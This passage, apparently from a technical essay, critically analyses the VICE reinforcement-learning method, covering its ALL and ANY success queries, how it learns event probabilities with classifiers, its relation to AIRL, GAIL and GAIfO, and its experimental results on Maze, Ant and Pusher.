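| HalfCheetah, minimum distance | 5.41 (2.67) | 2.01 (0.48) | 0.97 (0.46) |
| Lobber, average distance | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.59 (0.11) | 0.61 (0.12) |
| Lobber, minimum distance | 0.91 (0.01) | 0.36 (0.21) | 0.25 (0.20) |

Fu and colleagues conclude that ANY gets closer to the target at its best moment while keeping about the same average distance. This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is weak. In Lobber, the difference in minimum distance is 0.11, about half the variation between trials. In HalfCheetah the difference is larger, but the minimum listed for ALL (2.01) exceeds its average (1.33), so either there is a misprint or the two distances don't measure the same thing. The published conference version has the same numbers.

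The choice of query mattered even less once VICE learned the event probabilities. The final distances under ALL and ANY were 0.20 and 0.23 in the maze, 0.64 and 0.62 for the ant, and 0.09 and 0.11 for the arm that pushes a cylinder. Final distance measures only where the agent ends up, so it could miss an advantage of ANY in how close the agent gets along the way.

Learned probabilities raise a further difficulty for ANY. A conference reviewer of Fu and colleagues' paper objected that the theorems use the log of the event probability as the reward, while the algorithm uses the classifier's log-odds. ALL can use the log-odds because any number can serve as a reward, but ANY also needs $1-p_t$, the probability that the event does not happen. If the classifier outputs 0.8, the odds are 4, and using them as $p_t$ gives $1-4=-3$, which is not a probability.

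### Ten steps in a doubtful state

ANY has a deeper problem even when each event probability is correct, because it treats events at different steps as independent given the states and actions. If an agent spends ten steps in a state with an event probability of 0.3, ANY gives a success probability of $1-0.7^{10}=0.972$.

This is correct if each step brings an independent chance of success, as when a fisherman has a 30% chance of a bite each minute, but not if 0.3 reflects uncertainty about whether the state counts as success. Suppose a mug is half on the coaster, and the classifier outputs 0.3 because it is unclear whether the user would accept that. The user would accept it at all ten steps or at none, so the probability of at least one success remains 0.3 however long the mug stays there.

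*From Predictions to Decisions* (2021) has a coin example with the same structure. One agent believes that each toss independently lands tails with probability 1/3. Another believes there is a 2/3 chance that the coin always lands heads and a 1/3 chance that it always lands tails. They make the same prediction for any single toss, but the first agent's probability of ten tails in a row is 1 in 59,049, while the second's is 1 in 3. Checking single-step predictions can't distinguish the two agents, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated state by state and still lead to a wrong answer to the ANY query.

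The error changes which plan the agent chooses. Suppose the agent could instead spend the ten steps travelling to a state where success has probability 0.9, arriving at the last step. ANY scores this plan at 0.9 and waiting in the doubtful state at 0.972, so the agent waits, even though the true probabilities are 0.9 for travelling and 0.3 for waiting. Under ANY, even a state that the classifier rates as 5% likely to be a success scores above 0.9 after 45 steps. ALL errs in the other direction, giving ten steps in the doubtful state a probability of about 0.000006 instead of 0.3.

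The same objection applies to the hand-written probabilities in the HalfCheetah test, because $\exp(-d)$ measures closeness, not an independent chance of success at each step. Ten steps at a distance of 1.33 already give an ANY probability of 0.95, so the agent has little reason to move closer.

In research on audio, the ANY formula is known as "noisy-or". Wang, Li and Metze (2018), in *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning*, trained networks on recordings whose labels gave the sounds present but not their times. The networks produced a probability for each moment and combined these into one for the whole recording. They could locate speech sounds and other sound events when they combined the probabilities by taking the maximum, but not when they used noisy-or. This is only indirect evidence about control, which is a different task, but many small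 probabilities add up in the same way in both.

The maximum, the largest single $p_t$, also never overestimates the probability of at least one success (ANY), however the steps depend on each other. It is 0.3 for the ten doubtful steps, and 0.9 and 0.5 for the two example trajectories. But when each step does bring a fresh chance, the maximum leaves out the added chance of success from trying again.

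A fuller remedy is to add a variable that specifies which states count as success and hold it fixed through the episode. The agent would compute the ANY probability under each possibility and average the results. Tarbouriech and colleagues show why holding a hypothesis fixed also matters for choosing actions. In their chain of states, leaving partway is never optimal, but an agent that draws each action separately, according to its probability of being optimal, keeps leaving partway. If the agent conditions on its earlier actions having been optimal, it walks to the end once it has started.

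### Learning when success will come

In *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*, Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021) treat the time of success as unknown and infer it. They start from one desired state $g$ instead of a set of success examples. If the time is known, the problem is an AT query whose only reward is $\log p(g|s,a)$, the log-likelihood that the last action leads to $g$. The agent can learn this likelihood by training a model to predict the next state.

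For an unknown time, they assume a prior in which the outcome arrives at each next step with probability $w=0.01$, if it hasn't arrived yet. The agent also learns its own estimate $q_t$ of this arrival probability. The backup becomes

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=q_t\log p(g|s_t,a_t)+(1-q_t)E\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]-D_{KL}(q_t\,\|\,w).$$

The factor $1-q_t$ acts as a discount. If $q_t$ stays at 0.01, the discount is the familiar 0.99. The best $q_t$ instead compares the value of continuing with the value of arriving now:

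$$\log\frac{1-q_t}{q_t}=\log\frac{1-w}{w}+E[Q_{t+1}]-\log p(g|s_t,a_t).$$

If the two values are equal, the discount stays at 0.99. If continuing is worth 5 less than arriving now, the discount falls to 0.40. In the experiments, the discount also fell when the agent entered a state it couldn't recover from, which in effect ended the episode.

A general identity explains what the extra variable achieves. For positive numbers $A$ and $B$,

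$$\log\big(wA+(1-w)B\big)=\max_q\big[q\log A+(1-q)\log B-D_{KL}(q\,\|\,w)\big].$$

The left side, like the ANY recursion, is a logarithm of "now" plus "later", so sampling one next state at a time doesn't estimate it correctly. For a fixed $q$, the right side is linear in $\log B$, so single samples are enough. Rudner and colleagues point out that Fu and colleagues' method for an unknown time needs whole trajectories from the current policy, while their own can learn from stored steps.

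However, the result is a different query from ANY. The model evaluates success at one uncertain time, so a trajectory's success probability is a weighted average over its steps. Applied to event probabilities, this would give ten steps at 0.3 each an overall probability of 0.3, which avoids the accumulation problem. But with equal weights, the two example trajectories would score 0.37 and 0.5, the opposite order to ANY, because steps spent away from success lower the average even if success is nearly certain later.

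Rudner and colleagues tested the learned discount on six simulated tasks, four runs each, and measured the final distance to the goal as a percentage of the starting distance. Replacing the learned discount with a fixed 0.99 raised this percentage from 19% to 53% when a robot arm pushed an object in the Fetch task, and from 13% to 37% when an arm turned a faucet. The differences were much smaller in the other four tasks, and the fixed discount did slightly better in the simplest one, two-dimensional navigation.

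They also replaced the learned model of the next state with a crude one, a fixed distribution centred on the current state, and performance hardly changed. Under the crude model, $\log p(g|s,a)$ is a constant minus a multiple of the distance to the goal in the state coordinates. An ordinary distance reward may therefore account for much of the method's success on these tasks. That success is harder to reproduce with camera images, because the distance between two sets of pixels is a poor measure of how far a mug is from its coaster.

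## Learning event probabilities by alternating classifier and policy

All three queries need an event probability for every state and action. The HalfCheetah and Lobber tests used a formula for it, but VICE estimates it from success examples. The forward problem is to find a policy given the event probabilities. VICE addresses the inverse problem of finding event probabilities that would explain samples of the desired outcome.

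### Fitting event probabilities to examples

Fu and colleagues treat each success example as a random draw from $p(s,a|e=1)$, the distribution of states and actions given that the event happened. Bayes' rule relates this distribution to the event probability:

$$p_\theta(s,a|e=1)=\frac{p_\theta(e=1|s,a)\;\bar p(s,a)}{p_\theta(e=1)}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of a neural network, and $\bar p(s,a)$ is the share of time the reference policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. If $\bar p$ is uniform, success examples are most common where the event probability is highest. The model then has a simple form:

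$$p_\theta(s,a|e=1)=\frac{\exp f_\theta(s,a)}{Z_\theta},\qquad Z_\theta=\sum_{s,a}\exp f_\theta(s,a).$$

The network outputs the score $f_\theta$, which equals the log event probability plus a constant. The partition function $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Maximum likelihood looks for the weights that make the observed examples most probable. Write $p_E$ for the distribution of the success examples. Their average log-likelihood is $E_{p_E}[f_\theta]-\log Z_\theta$. The gradient of $\log Z_\theta$ is $\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\sum\exp(f_\theta)\nabla f_\theta$, which is just the average of $\nabla f_\theta$ under the model itself. So the gradient of the log-likelihood is

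$$E_{p_E}\big[\nabla f_\theta(s,a)\big]-E_{p_\theta}\big[\nabla f_\theta(s,a)\big].$$

The first term raises the score where the success examples are. The second lowers it wherever the model currently puts probability. (Fu and colleagues print this equation with $\log p_\theta(s,a|e=1)$ in place of $f_\theta$. Read literally, that makes the second term zero, because the gradient of a log-probability always averages to zero under its own distribution. The second term only matters for the unnormalised score.)

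Suppose the model for the line of ten states ignores actions and stores one score per state, with every score starting at 0. It therefore starts by giving each state a probability of 0.1. If all the success examples are in state 4, the gradient is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for the score of state 4 and −0.1 for each of the other nine scores. Once the model gives state 4 a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that state's score is only 0.01.

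Success examples alone do not determine the overall scale of the event probabilities. A model with event probability 0.8 at the goal and 0.08 elsewhere has the same $p(s,a|e=1)$ as one with 0.1 and 0.01, because the common factor cancels in Bayes' rule. Under ALL or AT, this factor only adds a constant to the reward, but under ANY it changes the answer. For example, sixteen steps at the goal give an ANY probability of practically 1 with the first model and 0.81 with the second.

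### Getting samples from the model

The first term of the gradient is easy to estimate by averaging over the examples. The second is a sum over all states. The line has only ten, but a 64 by 64 colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, and no computer can sum over all possible images, so estimating this term requires samples from the model.

VICE uses the policy to produce these samples. Minimising the KL divergence from the policy's trajectory distribution to the model's gives maximum-entropy reinforcement learning with $f_\theta$ as the reward. A policy that solves this problem visits states and actions about as often as they occur under the model, so running it amounts to sampling from the model. Training the policy therefore both teaches the agent the task and supplies the samples for the second term of the gradient.

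At first, though, the policy is poor and its samples come from the wrong distribution. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of the model's density to the policy's. The correction is fragile. If the policy reaches the goal in one step out of a thousand and the model puts nearly all its probability there, that single step gets a weight of about 1,000 and decides the whole estimate. Guided cost learning, an earlier method for inferring a reward from demonstrations, reduces this problem by mixing the demonstrations in with the policy's samples. With an equal mixture, and with the model's own density standing in for that of the demonstrations, the weight is

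$$\frac{p_\theta}{\tfrac12p_\theta+\tfrac12\pi},$$

which can never exceed 2.

This weight looks like the output of a classifier. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that the resemblance is exact. An ordinary discriminator has to learn the ratio of two unknown densities. But the policy's density is known, because the policy network computes the probability of each action it takes. Finn and colleagues inserted this density into the discriminator's formula, so the discriminator only has to learn the density of the examples.

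They proved three facts about this discriminator for whole trajectories. First, the value of $Z$ that minimises the discriminator's loss is the importance-sampling estimate of the partition function. Second, with that $Z$, the gradient of the discriminator's loss is the gradient of the maximum-entropy likelihood, if the importance weights are treated as constants when differentiating. Third, the policy's loss, which is minus the log-odds, equals the learned cost minus the policy's entropy, up to a constant.

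VICE adapts AIRL, a method whose discriminator classifies single state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and compared it with the trajectory version, which they believed had not been tested before. When both had to imitate a simulated ant, the trajectory version scored 461, AIRL 1,239 and the expert 1,538. Using whole trajectories proved impractical because the discriminator easily memorises them, and its output then gives the policy little information about which steps to change.

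### A discriminator that contains the policy

With $f_\theta$ short for $f_\theta(s,a)$ and $\pi$ short for $\pi(a|s)$, the discriminator for a single state and action is

$$D_\theta=\frac{\exp f_\theta}{\exp f_\theta+\pi}.$$

Since $1-D_\theta=\pi/(\exp f_\theta+\pi)$, the odds are $\exp f_\theta/\pi$ and the log-odds reward is

$$\log D_\theta(s,a)-\log\big(1-D_\theta(s,a)\big)=f_\theta(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s).$$

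Summed over an episode and averaged over the policy's behaviour, the log-odds give the maximum-entropy objective $J(\pi)$ with $f_\theta$ as the reward. They already include the entropy bonus, so a program that uses them as its reward doesn't have to add it again. For the same $f_\theta$, the reward is higher when the policy is less likely to take the action. For example, if $\exp f_\theta=0.3$ and the policy takes the action with probability 0.6, then $D_\theta=1/3$ and the reward is −0.69. If the probability is 0.1 instead, then $D_\theta=0.75$ and the reward is 1.10.

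It remains to show that training this discriminator follows the likelihood gradient. Logistic regression maximises the average of $\log D_\theta$ over the examples plus the average of $\log(1-D_\theta)$ over the policy's samples. The policy does not depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla\log D_\theta=(1-D_\theta)\nabla f_\theta$ and $\nabla\log(1-D_\theta)=-D_\theta\nabla f_\theta$. The policy's samples have density $\rho(s)\pi(a|s)$, written $\rho\pi$ for short, so the gradient is

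$$E_{p_E}[\nabla f_\theta]-\Big(E_{p_E}[D_\theta\nabla f_\theta]+E_{\rho\pi}[D_\theta\nabla f_\theta]\Big).$$

The first term already matches the likelihood gradient. For the bracket, define $\hat p(s,a)=\rho(s)\exp f_\theta(s,a)$. Multiplying the top and bottom of $D_\theta$ by $\rho(s)$ gives $D_\theta=\hat p/(\hat p+\rho\pi)$, and the bracket becomes

$$\sum_{s,a}\hat p(s,a)\;\frac{p_E(s,a)+\rho(s)\pi(a|s)}{\hat p(s,a)+\rho(s)\pi(a|s)}\;\nabla f_\theta(s,a).$$

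The fraction is an importance-sampling correction that equals 1 when $\hat p$ fits the examples. The bracket then reduces to the average of $\nabla f_\theta$ under $\hat p$. If $\hat p$ is also the model's distribution of states and actions, this average is the second term of the likelihood gradient.

For this last step, Fu, Luo and Levine require the policy to maximise the objective for the current $f_\theta$. That condition seems slightly too weak. For example, if all three actions have a score of 0 at the last step of an episode, the optimal policy chooses each with probability 1/3, but $\exp f_\theta$ is 1 for each, so $\hat p$ is three times too large. At earlier steps, the optimal policy also takes later rewards into account, but $\exp f_\theta$ does so only if the score includes them. The two distributions agree when $\exp f_\theta(s,a)$ equals the optimal policy's probability of the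 action.

If the policy reproduces the examples exactly, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, and then $f_\theta=\log\pi_E$, where $\pi_E$ is the policy that generated the examples. The classifier's gradient and the likelihood gradient therefore agree at the end of successful training, but only approximately before then. The argument also assumes that some policy generated the examples, which is reasonable for AIRL's demonstrations but not for a set of photographs of finished tasks.

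### The algorithm

Fu and colleagues summarise VICE in a few lines of pseudocode:

1. Obtain success examples, each consisting of a state and an action.
2. Start with an untrained policy $\pi$ and an untrained discriminator $D_\theta$.
3. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for $N$ rounds.
4. Run $\pi$ and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
5. Train $D_\theta$ by logistic regression, with the success examples as positives and the recorded states and actions as negatives.
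6. Update $\pi$ for the current event probabilities, using the objective for ALL, AT or ANY.

In the main experiments $N$ was 150 for the maze and 1,000 for the ant and the arm, with batches of 5,000 and 10,000. Step 6 improves the policy without fully optimising it, so the condition for matching gradients rarely holds exactly. Solving the whole control problem in every round would take far more computation.

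Step 1 requires actions, but a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't record any, and the experiments used success states as the only supervision. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) describes a later method that also trains a classifier on success examples, and it fills in the missing action at each success state by sampling from the current policy. If VICE did the same, the action probabilities would be equal in both classes and would cancel. The optimal classifier's log-odds would then be $\log\big(p_E(s)/\rho(s)\big)$, which depends only on the state and contains no entropy bonus.

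A conference reviewer asked whether VICE uses the discriminator that contains the policy or an ordinary one. The formula in the published paper includes $\pi(a|s)$, but the pseudocode contains only the term "binary discriminator". The choice may make little difference to the final behaviour. On four benchmark imitation tasks, Fu, Luo and Levine found hardly any difference between AIRL and GAIL, whose discriminator is an ordinary network.

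### From trajectories to single states

The policy update compares the policy's whole trajectories with the model's, whereas the examples are single states and actions. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues link the two with a bound for each query. The bounds hold because ignoring some variables never increases a KL divergence. For example, if the policy's trajectories have a divergence of 0.5 from the model's, their states at step 7 have a divergence of at most 0.5.

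Let $q(\tau)$ be the distribution of trajectories that the policy produces. For the AT query the examples come from the event time $k$, and

$$D_{KL}\big(q(s_k,a_k)\,\|\,p_\theta(s_k,a_k|e_k=1)\big)\le D_{KL}\big(q(\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau|e_k=1)\big).$$

Training the policy reduces the right-hand side, which limits the left-hand side. To draw samples from the policy, one runs full episodes and keeps only step $k$ of each.

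For ALL, the examples come from all $T$ steps of successful trajectories, pooled together. The divergence between two averages is at most the average of the divergences, so

$$D_{KL}\Big(\tfrac1T\sum_t q(s_t,a_t)\,\Big\|\,\tfrac1T\sum_t p_\theta(s_t,a_t|e_{1:T}=1)\Big)\le D_{KL}\big(q(\tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(\tau|e_{1:T}=1)\big).$$

Here every visited state counts as a sample.

For ANY, the examples come from the first time the event happens, $t^*$. Fu and colleagues state a similar bound with $\sum_t q(s_t,a_t)\,p(t^*=t)$ as the policy's side, but the inequality can fail as printed. Suppose half of all episodes visit the goal at step 1 and then leave it, and the other half arrive at step 2, the last one. Every episode contains a success, so conditioning on ANY changes nothing, and a policy that behaves this way has a trajectory divergence of 0. All the examples are at the goal. But the printed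 sum uses the policy's states at each step from every episode, including those in which the event didn't happen at that step, so half of its weight lies away from the goal and its divergence from the examples is infinite.

A simple repair is to draw the time of the first event from the model for each trajectory and keep the state at that time. The bound then holds because this treats the policy's trajectories and the model's in the same way. This is close to what Fu and colleagues recommend for collecting samples under ANY, which is to run full episodes and use the first state in which an event occurs.

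### The wrong negatives

The bounds justify the policy update. The classifier update has a gap that Fu and colleagues acknowledge in the same appendix, where they describe the connection to the likelihood as approximate. To arrive at the discriminator formula, they write the density of the examples and the density of the policy's samples with the same state distribution $\bar p(s)$, which belongs to the reference policy and which they take to be uniform. It then cancels and leaves the event probability in the numerator, with the event probability plus $\pi(a|s)$ in the denominator. (A learned constant absorbs the missing normalisation. The paper prints it as an addition to the event probability, but Bayes' rule makes it a factor.)

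The actual negatives come from the policy's visitation distribution $\rho(s)$. This distribution is not uniform even for the reference policy, which chooses actions uniformly. On the line, an agent that moves at random for 20 steps spends about 37% of its time in state 0 and less than 1% in state 9.

One can work out what the classifier learns instead. With a flexible network, the best odds are $p_E(s,a)/(\rho(s)\pi(a|s))$. Setting these equal to $\exp f_\theta/\pi$ gives

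$$\exp f_\theta(s,a)=\frac{p_E(s,a)}{\rho(s)}.$$

The derivation requires $\bar p(s)$ in the denominator. The learned event probability is therefore too low in states the policy visits often and too high in states it rarely visits. If the agent on the line improves from spending 5% of its time in state 4 to spending 80%, the state's score falls by $\log16\approx2.8$, even though the chance that it counts as a success has not changed.

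The error can affect behaviour. Suppose states 4 and 5 are both successes and the examples show them equally often. Their true event probabilities would be equal, so an agent in state 4 would have no reason to leave. But if it stays there, the score of the unvisited state 5 rises without limit, and the policy update sends the agent to state 5. Training then favours an agent that splits its time between them, although the user would have accepted either.

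Correcting the negatives would require weighting each one by $\bar p(s)/\rho(s)$, and so estimating how often the policy visits each state. When the states are images, this is about as hard as the problem that using a classifier was supposed to avoid.

The choice of query adds a second problem with the negatives. In theory, the negatives are the policy's states at step $k$ under AT, and its states when the event first happens under ANY. Step 5 of the algorithm instead uses all visited states for every query, and Singh and colleagues describe VICE the same way. An agent that walks straight to state 4 and stays there is always in state 4 at the moment of success, like the examples, so under AT or ANY the classifier should output 0.5 there and have nothing left to correct. With all visited states as negatives, the classifier can still perfectly separate the states on the way to the goal from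 the examples, even though the agent has done everything the user asked.

For ALL, using every visited state is right, but photographs of the end result are the wrong examples. Fu and colleagues note that the ALL query corresponds to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning and requires full demonstrations, because the examples have to come from every step. On the line, no policy that starts in state 0 can spend more than 80% of a 20-step episode in state 4, so none can match examples that are all in state 4. Training therefore cannot reach the case in which the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere and the gradients agree exactly. Longer episodes shrink the discrepancy, because in 1,000 steps the agent could spend 99.6% of its time at the goal.

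Using all visited states as negatives has a practical advantage that isn't part of the theory. If only states at the event time served as negatives, the classifier would have no data on most of the route to the goal, the same weakness that makes fixed classifiers fail. With ANY, nobody observes when the event happens either, so the algorithm would have to sample event times from the probabilities it is trying to learn.

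### Photographs as random draws

The likelihood assumes that success examples are draws from $p(s,a|e=1)$ and that whoever generated them was following one of the three queries. Neither assumption holds when users photograph a finished task, because they arrange the objects by hand and photograph whichever arrangements occur to them.

If states 4 and 5 are equally good but the user photographs state 4 nine times as often, the fitted event probability of state 4 is nine times that of state 5, even with uniform negatives. Under the ALL query, the agent then receives $\log 9\approx2.2$ less reward for each step in state 5 than for each step in state 4. The likelihood is the same whether a state is less successful or the user happened to photograph it less.

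The classifier can also overfit. The policy produces new negatives in every round, but the positives stay the same, so a large network can learn to recognise individual positives. According to Singh and colleagues, preventing this can take several thousand success examples, which is a lot of photographs to ask a user to collect.

### Maze, Ant and Pusher

VICE uses so many approximations that the case for it depends on experiments, mainly the three simulated tasks on which Fu and colleagues compared it with a fixed classifier.

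In Maze, the agent sees the maze from above in a 64 by 64 colour image, controls the forces on a moving point, and learns from 1,000 success examples. In Ant, the agent receives joint angles and coordinates instead of images, controls the torque at each joint, and learns from 500 success examples. In Pusher, the cylinder-pushing task, the arm has seven joints. The agent receives 64 by 64 images along with joint angles and speeds, and learns from 10,000 success examples. For Pusher, Fu and colleagues first trained the policy's image-processing layers to compress and reconstruct images from random behaviour, so the policy did not have to learn to process images from the reward alone.

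Fu and colleagues trained the fixed classifier on equal numbers of success examples and states from a random policy. A second alternative to VICE was a sparse success reward, which the agent earned inside a region around the goal. This reward uses the simulator's signal of every true success, which VICE never receives. They included it to indicate how hard the tasks are.

The table shows the average final distance to the goal over five random seeds, with the spread between runs in brackets. The sparse reward does not depend on the query, so it has one result per task.

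| Task and query | VICE | Fixed classifier | Sparse success reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.35 (0.29) | 0.11 (0.01) |
| Maze, ANY | 0.23 (0.15) | 0.37 (0.21) | |
| Ant, ALL | 0.64 (0.32) | 2.71 (0.75) | 1.61 (1.35) |
| Ant, ANY | 0.62 (0.55) | 3.93 (1.56) | |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.09 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.03) |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.01) | |

VICE's advantage is clearest in Pusher, where its final distance was roughly half that of the sparse reward and well under half that of the fixed classifier, with very little variation between runs. In Ant, its advantage over the fixed classifier is also large compared with the spread. Its advantage over the sparse reward is less certain, because the averages differ by about 1 metre but the sparse-reward runs vary by 1.35. Some of those runs may have reached the goal region by chance while others never found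 it, which would explain the wide spread, since an agent gets no reward until it reaches the region.

In Maze, the sparse reward was best and most consistent. VICE had a lower average distance than the fixed classifier, but the difference of about 0.15 is no larger than the spread of either method, so five runs are too few to tell which is better. Fu and colleagues write that VICE solved all three tasks consistently. That overstates the Maze result, where the spread under ALL is almost as large as the average distance.

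For Pusher they added an engineered reward,

$$-0.2\,\|x_{\text{block}}-x_{\text{arm}}\|-\|x_{\text{block}}-x_{\text{goal}}\|.$$

The first term rewards moving the arm towards the cylinder, which the arm must reach before it can push, and the second rewards moving the cylinder towards the goal. A robot with only a camera cannot compute either term directly. Fu and colleagues plot the learning curves and judge VICE comparable to this reward. This is a strong result for a method given only images of the finished task, although the comparison covers a single task.

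The VICE paper also describes success examples as much weaker supervision than true success signals. This is right in one respect, because the person doesn't have to judge anything during training. But 10,000 examples are easy to collect only in simulation. Arranging and photographing that many real scenes, at one every five seconds, would take about 14 hours.

The experiment shows more about alternating classifier and policy training than about the derivation behind it. VICE differs from the fixed classifier in where its negative examples come from, how often it retrains, and whether the discriminator includes the policy. Fu and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so a plain discriminator retrained each round on the policy's latest states might have done just as well. They also did not try a fixed classifier with better negatives, such as states saved from an earlier VICE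 run, which might have closed part of the gap in Ant.

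## How far VICE is adversarial imitation from states

VICE's training loop closely resembles adversarial imitation, in which a policy trains until a discriminator can no longer tell its behaviour from given examples. The best-known method of this kind is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) (Ho and Ermon, 2016). Fu and colleagues acknowledge the connection, writing of their learning step, "Our objective is imitation". They also describe the agent's goal as making the desired events as probable as possible. These aims differ, and whether they lead to the same policy depends on the examples, the length of the episode and the form of the reward.

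### Matching a demonstrator

GAIL learns from demonstrations, recorded as pairs of a state and the action the demonstrator took there. Write $p_E(s,a)$ for their distribution and $\rho(s)\pi(a|s)$, or $\rho\pi$ for short, for the policy's. With $D$ as the probability that a pair came from the demonstrator, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;E_{p_E}[\log D(s,a)]+E_{\rho\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi).$$

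Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ is its weight. Ho and Ermon swap the class labels, which changes nothing. The entropy term matters less than in VICE's derivation, since Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to 0 in more than 80% of their successful experiments, according to *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018).

For the best possible $D$, the first two terms equal $2D_{JS}-2\log2$, where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $\rho$ with the half-and-half mixture $m=\tfrac12(p+\rho)$, it is

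$$D_{JS}(p,\rho)=\tfrac12D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,m).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 when the distributions are equal and reaches its maximum, $\log 2\approx0.693$, when they don't overlap. Recent work, such as *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), still states GAIL's objective as this divergence minus weighted entropy.

Ho and Ermon began by asking what policy results from inferring a reward from the demonstrations and then running reinforcement learning on it, rather than starting from a classifier. If the reward can be any function of state and action, with no penalty on its shape, the resulting policy visits each state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does. The inferred reward acts as a set of Lagrange multipliers, which are weights on violations of constraints. Each constraint requires the policy to spend the same share of its time in one state-action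 pair as the demonstrator does, and the multipliers settle at values where the policy meets every constraint.

This only works if some policy can meet all the constraints. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected number of visits to a pair, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. Ho and Ermon use a standard result that a non-negative $\mu$ belongs to some policy exactly when, for every state,

$$\sum_a\mu(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}p(s|s',a')\,\mu(s',a'),$$

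where $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states. Visits to a state must equal starts there plus arrivals from elsewhere. Demonstrations satisfy this automatically, apart from sampling noise, because a demonstrator produced them by acting in the same environment.

Success examples generally do not match the state distribution of any policy. On the line of ten states, every episode starts in state 0, so any policy spends at least 5% of a 20-step episode there, while the examples are all in state 4. If the inferred reward subtracts $C$ for each step in state 0, every policy loses at least $0.05C$ per step on average and the examples lose nothing. Raising $C$ widens this gap without limit, so the unrestricted inference problem has no solution. GAIL's regularizer on the shape of the reward removes this difficulty, because the Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds 0.693, however different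 the two distributions are.

### Leaving out the actions

Photographs do not record actions, and neither do videos of people doing a task. Torabi and colleagues adapted GAIL to this case by replacing each state-action pair with a pair of consecutive states. Their method, generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), solves

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;E_{p_E}[\log D(s,s')]+E_\pi[\log(1-D(s,s'))],$$

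and gives the policy the reward $-\log(1-D(s,s'))$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$.

Torabi and colleagues chose pairs of consecutive states because single states can leave the behaviour undetermined. Suppose ten states form a ring. An agent that walks clockwise and one that walks anticlockwise both spend 10% of their time in each state, so a discriminator given one state at a time cannot tell them apart, but one given consecutive states can. Torabi and colleagues argue that two earlier adversarial methods, which imitated single states, may fail on cyclic tasks for this reason. The objection applies equally to VICE with photographs, because a photograph can specify a mug on a coaster but not which way a wheel should turn.

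When learning from demonstrations, leaving out the actions made surprisingly little difference. In simulated tasks such as hopping and walking, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which was given the demonstrator's actions. When GAIfO learned from camera images, it fell short of the demonstrator but matched an agent trained on the true reward with the same kind of images. Torabi and colleagues suggest that the shortfall comes from learning from images in general, not from the missing actions.

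In a further experiment, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, compared AIRL with behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. With four demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored −62 on the simulated runner HalfCheetah and 82 on the ant, against 8,043 and 6,024 for AIRL. They attribute most of the gap to AIRL's matching of the states as well as the actions. The comparison isn't entirely clean, since AIRL also trains on new experience from the environment, while behavioural cloning trains only on the recordings. Still, both experiments suggest that most of the useful information in a demonstration lies in its states, of which a success example keeps only the last.

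VICE's discriminator, $D=\exp f(s)/(\exp f(s)+\pi(a|s))$, needs an action for every example because it contains $\pi(a|s)$. Singh and colleagues draw the missing action from the current policy. An ordinary classifier's output would then be independent of the action, but $D$ still varies with it, even when the score $f(s)$ depends only on the state.

One can still work out what it learns. Write $p(s)$ for the distribution of the success states. The positives have density $p(s)\pi(a|s)$ and the negatives, if they come from the current policy, $\rho(s)\pi(a|s)$. For a flexible network, the derivative of the logistic objective with respect to $f(s)$ must be zero in each state:

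$$p(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big(1-D(s,a)\big)-\rho(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)D(s,a)=0.$$

With $\bar D(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)D(s,a)$ for the average over actions, this becomes $p(1-\bar D)=\rho\bar D$, and therefore

$$\bar D(s)=\frac{p(s)}{p(s)+\rho(s)}.$$

The output of Singh and colleagues' discriminator, averaged over actions, is exactly the output of the best plain classifier on states.

The rewards differ slightly. Suppose $p/\rho=1.25$ in some state and the policy takes its three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Solving the condition gives $D=0.475$ for the common action and 0.879 for the other two. Their average under the policy is 0.556, the same as the plain classifier's output. The log-odds are −0.10 and 1.98, which average to 0.32 under the policy, compared with $\log1.25=0.22$ for the plain classifier. The two rewards agree exactly when the policy is uniform or always takes the same action.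 Otherwise, the discriminator gives extra reward for rare actions, as the entropy bonus requires, and the average reward is slightly higher than the plain classifier's.

The KL divergence splits in a way that makes clear what VICE gives up. If the examples came from a demonstrator with policy $\pi_E$,

$$D_{KL}(\rho\pi\,\|\,p\,\pi_E)=D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)+E_\rho\big[D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E)\big].$$

The first term compares states and the second compares actions within each state. Drawing the examples' actions from $\pi$ replaces $\pi_E$ with $\pi$ and sets the second term to zero, so only the comparison of states remains.

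Singh and colleagues argue that this doesn't change the result of training, because at convergence the policy approaches the expert's and the sampled actions have the right distribution. The argument holds for demonstrations the policy can reproduce, but a photograph of a finished task doesn't come from an expert policy. This doesn't matter in most of the tasks considered here, because a mug on a coaster is a success whatever the arm does next. It would matter if success depended on the action itself, such as pressing a button at the right moment.

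### Which divergence each reward reduces

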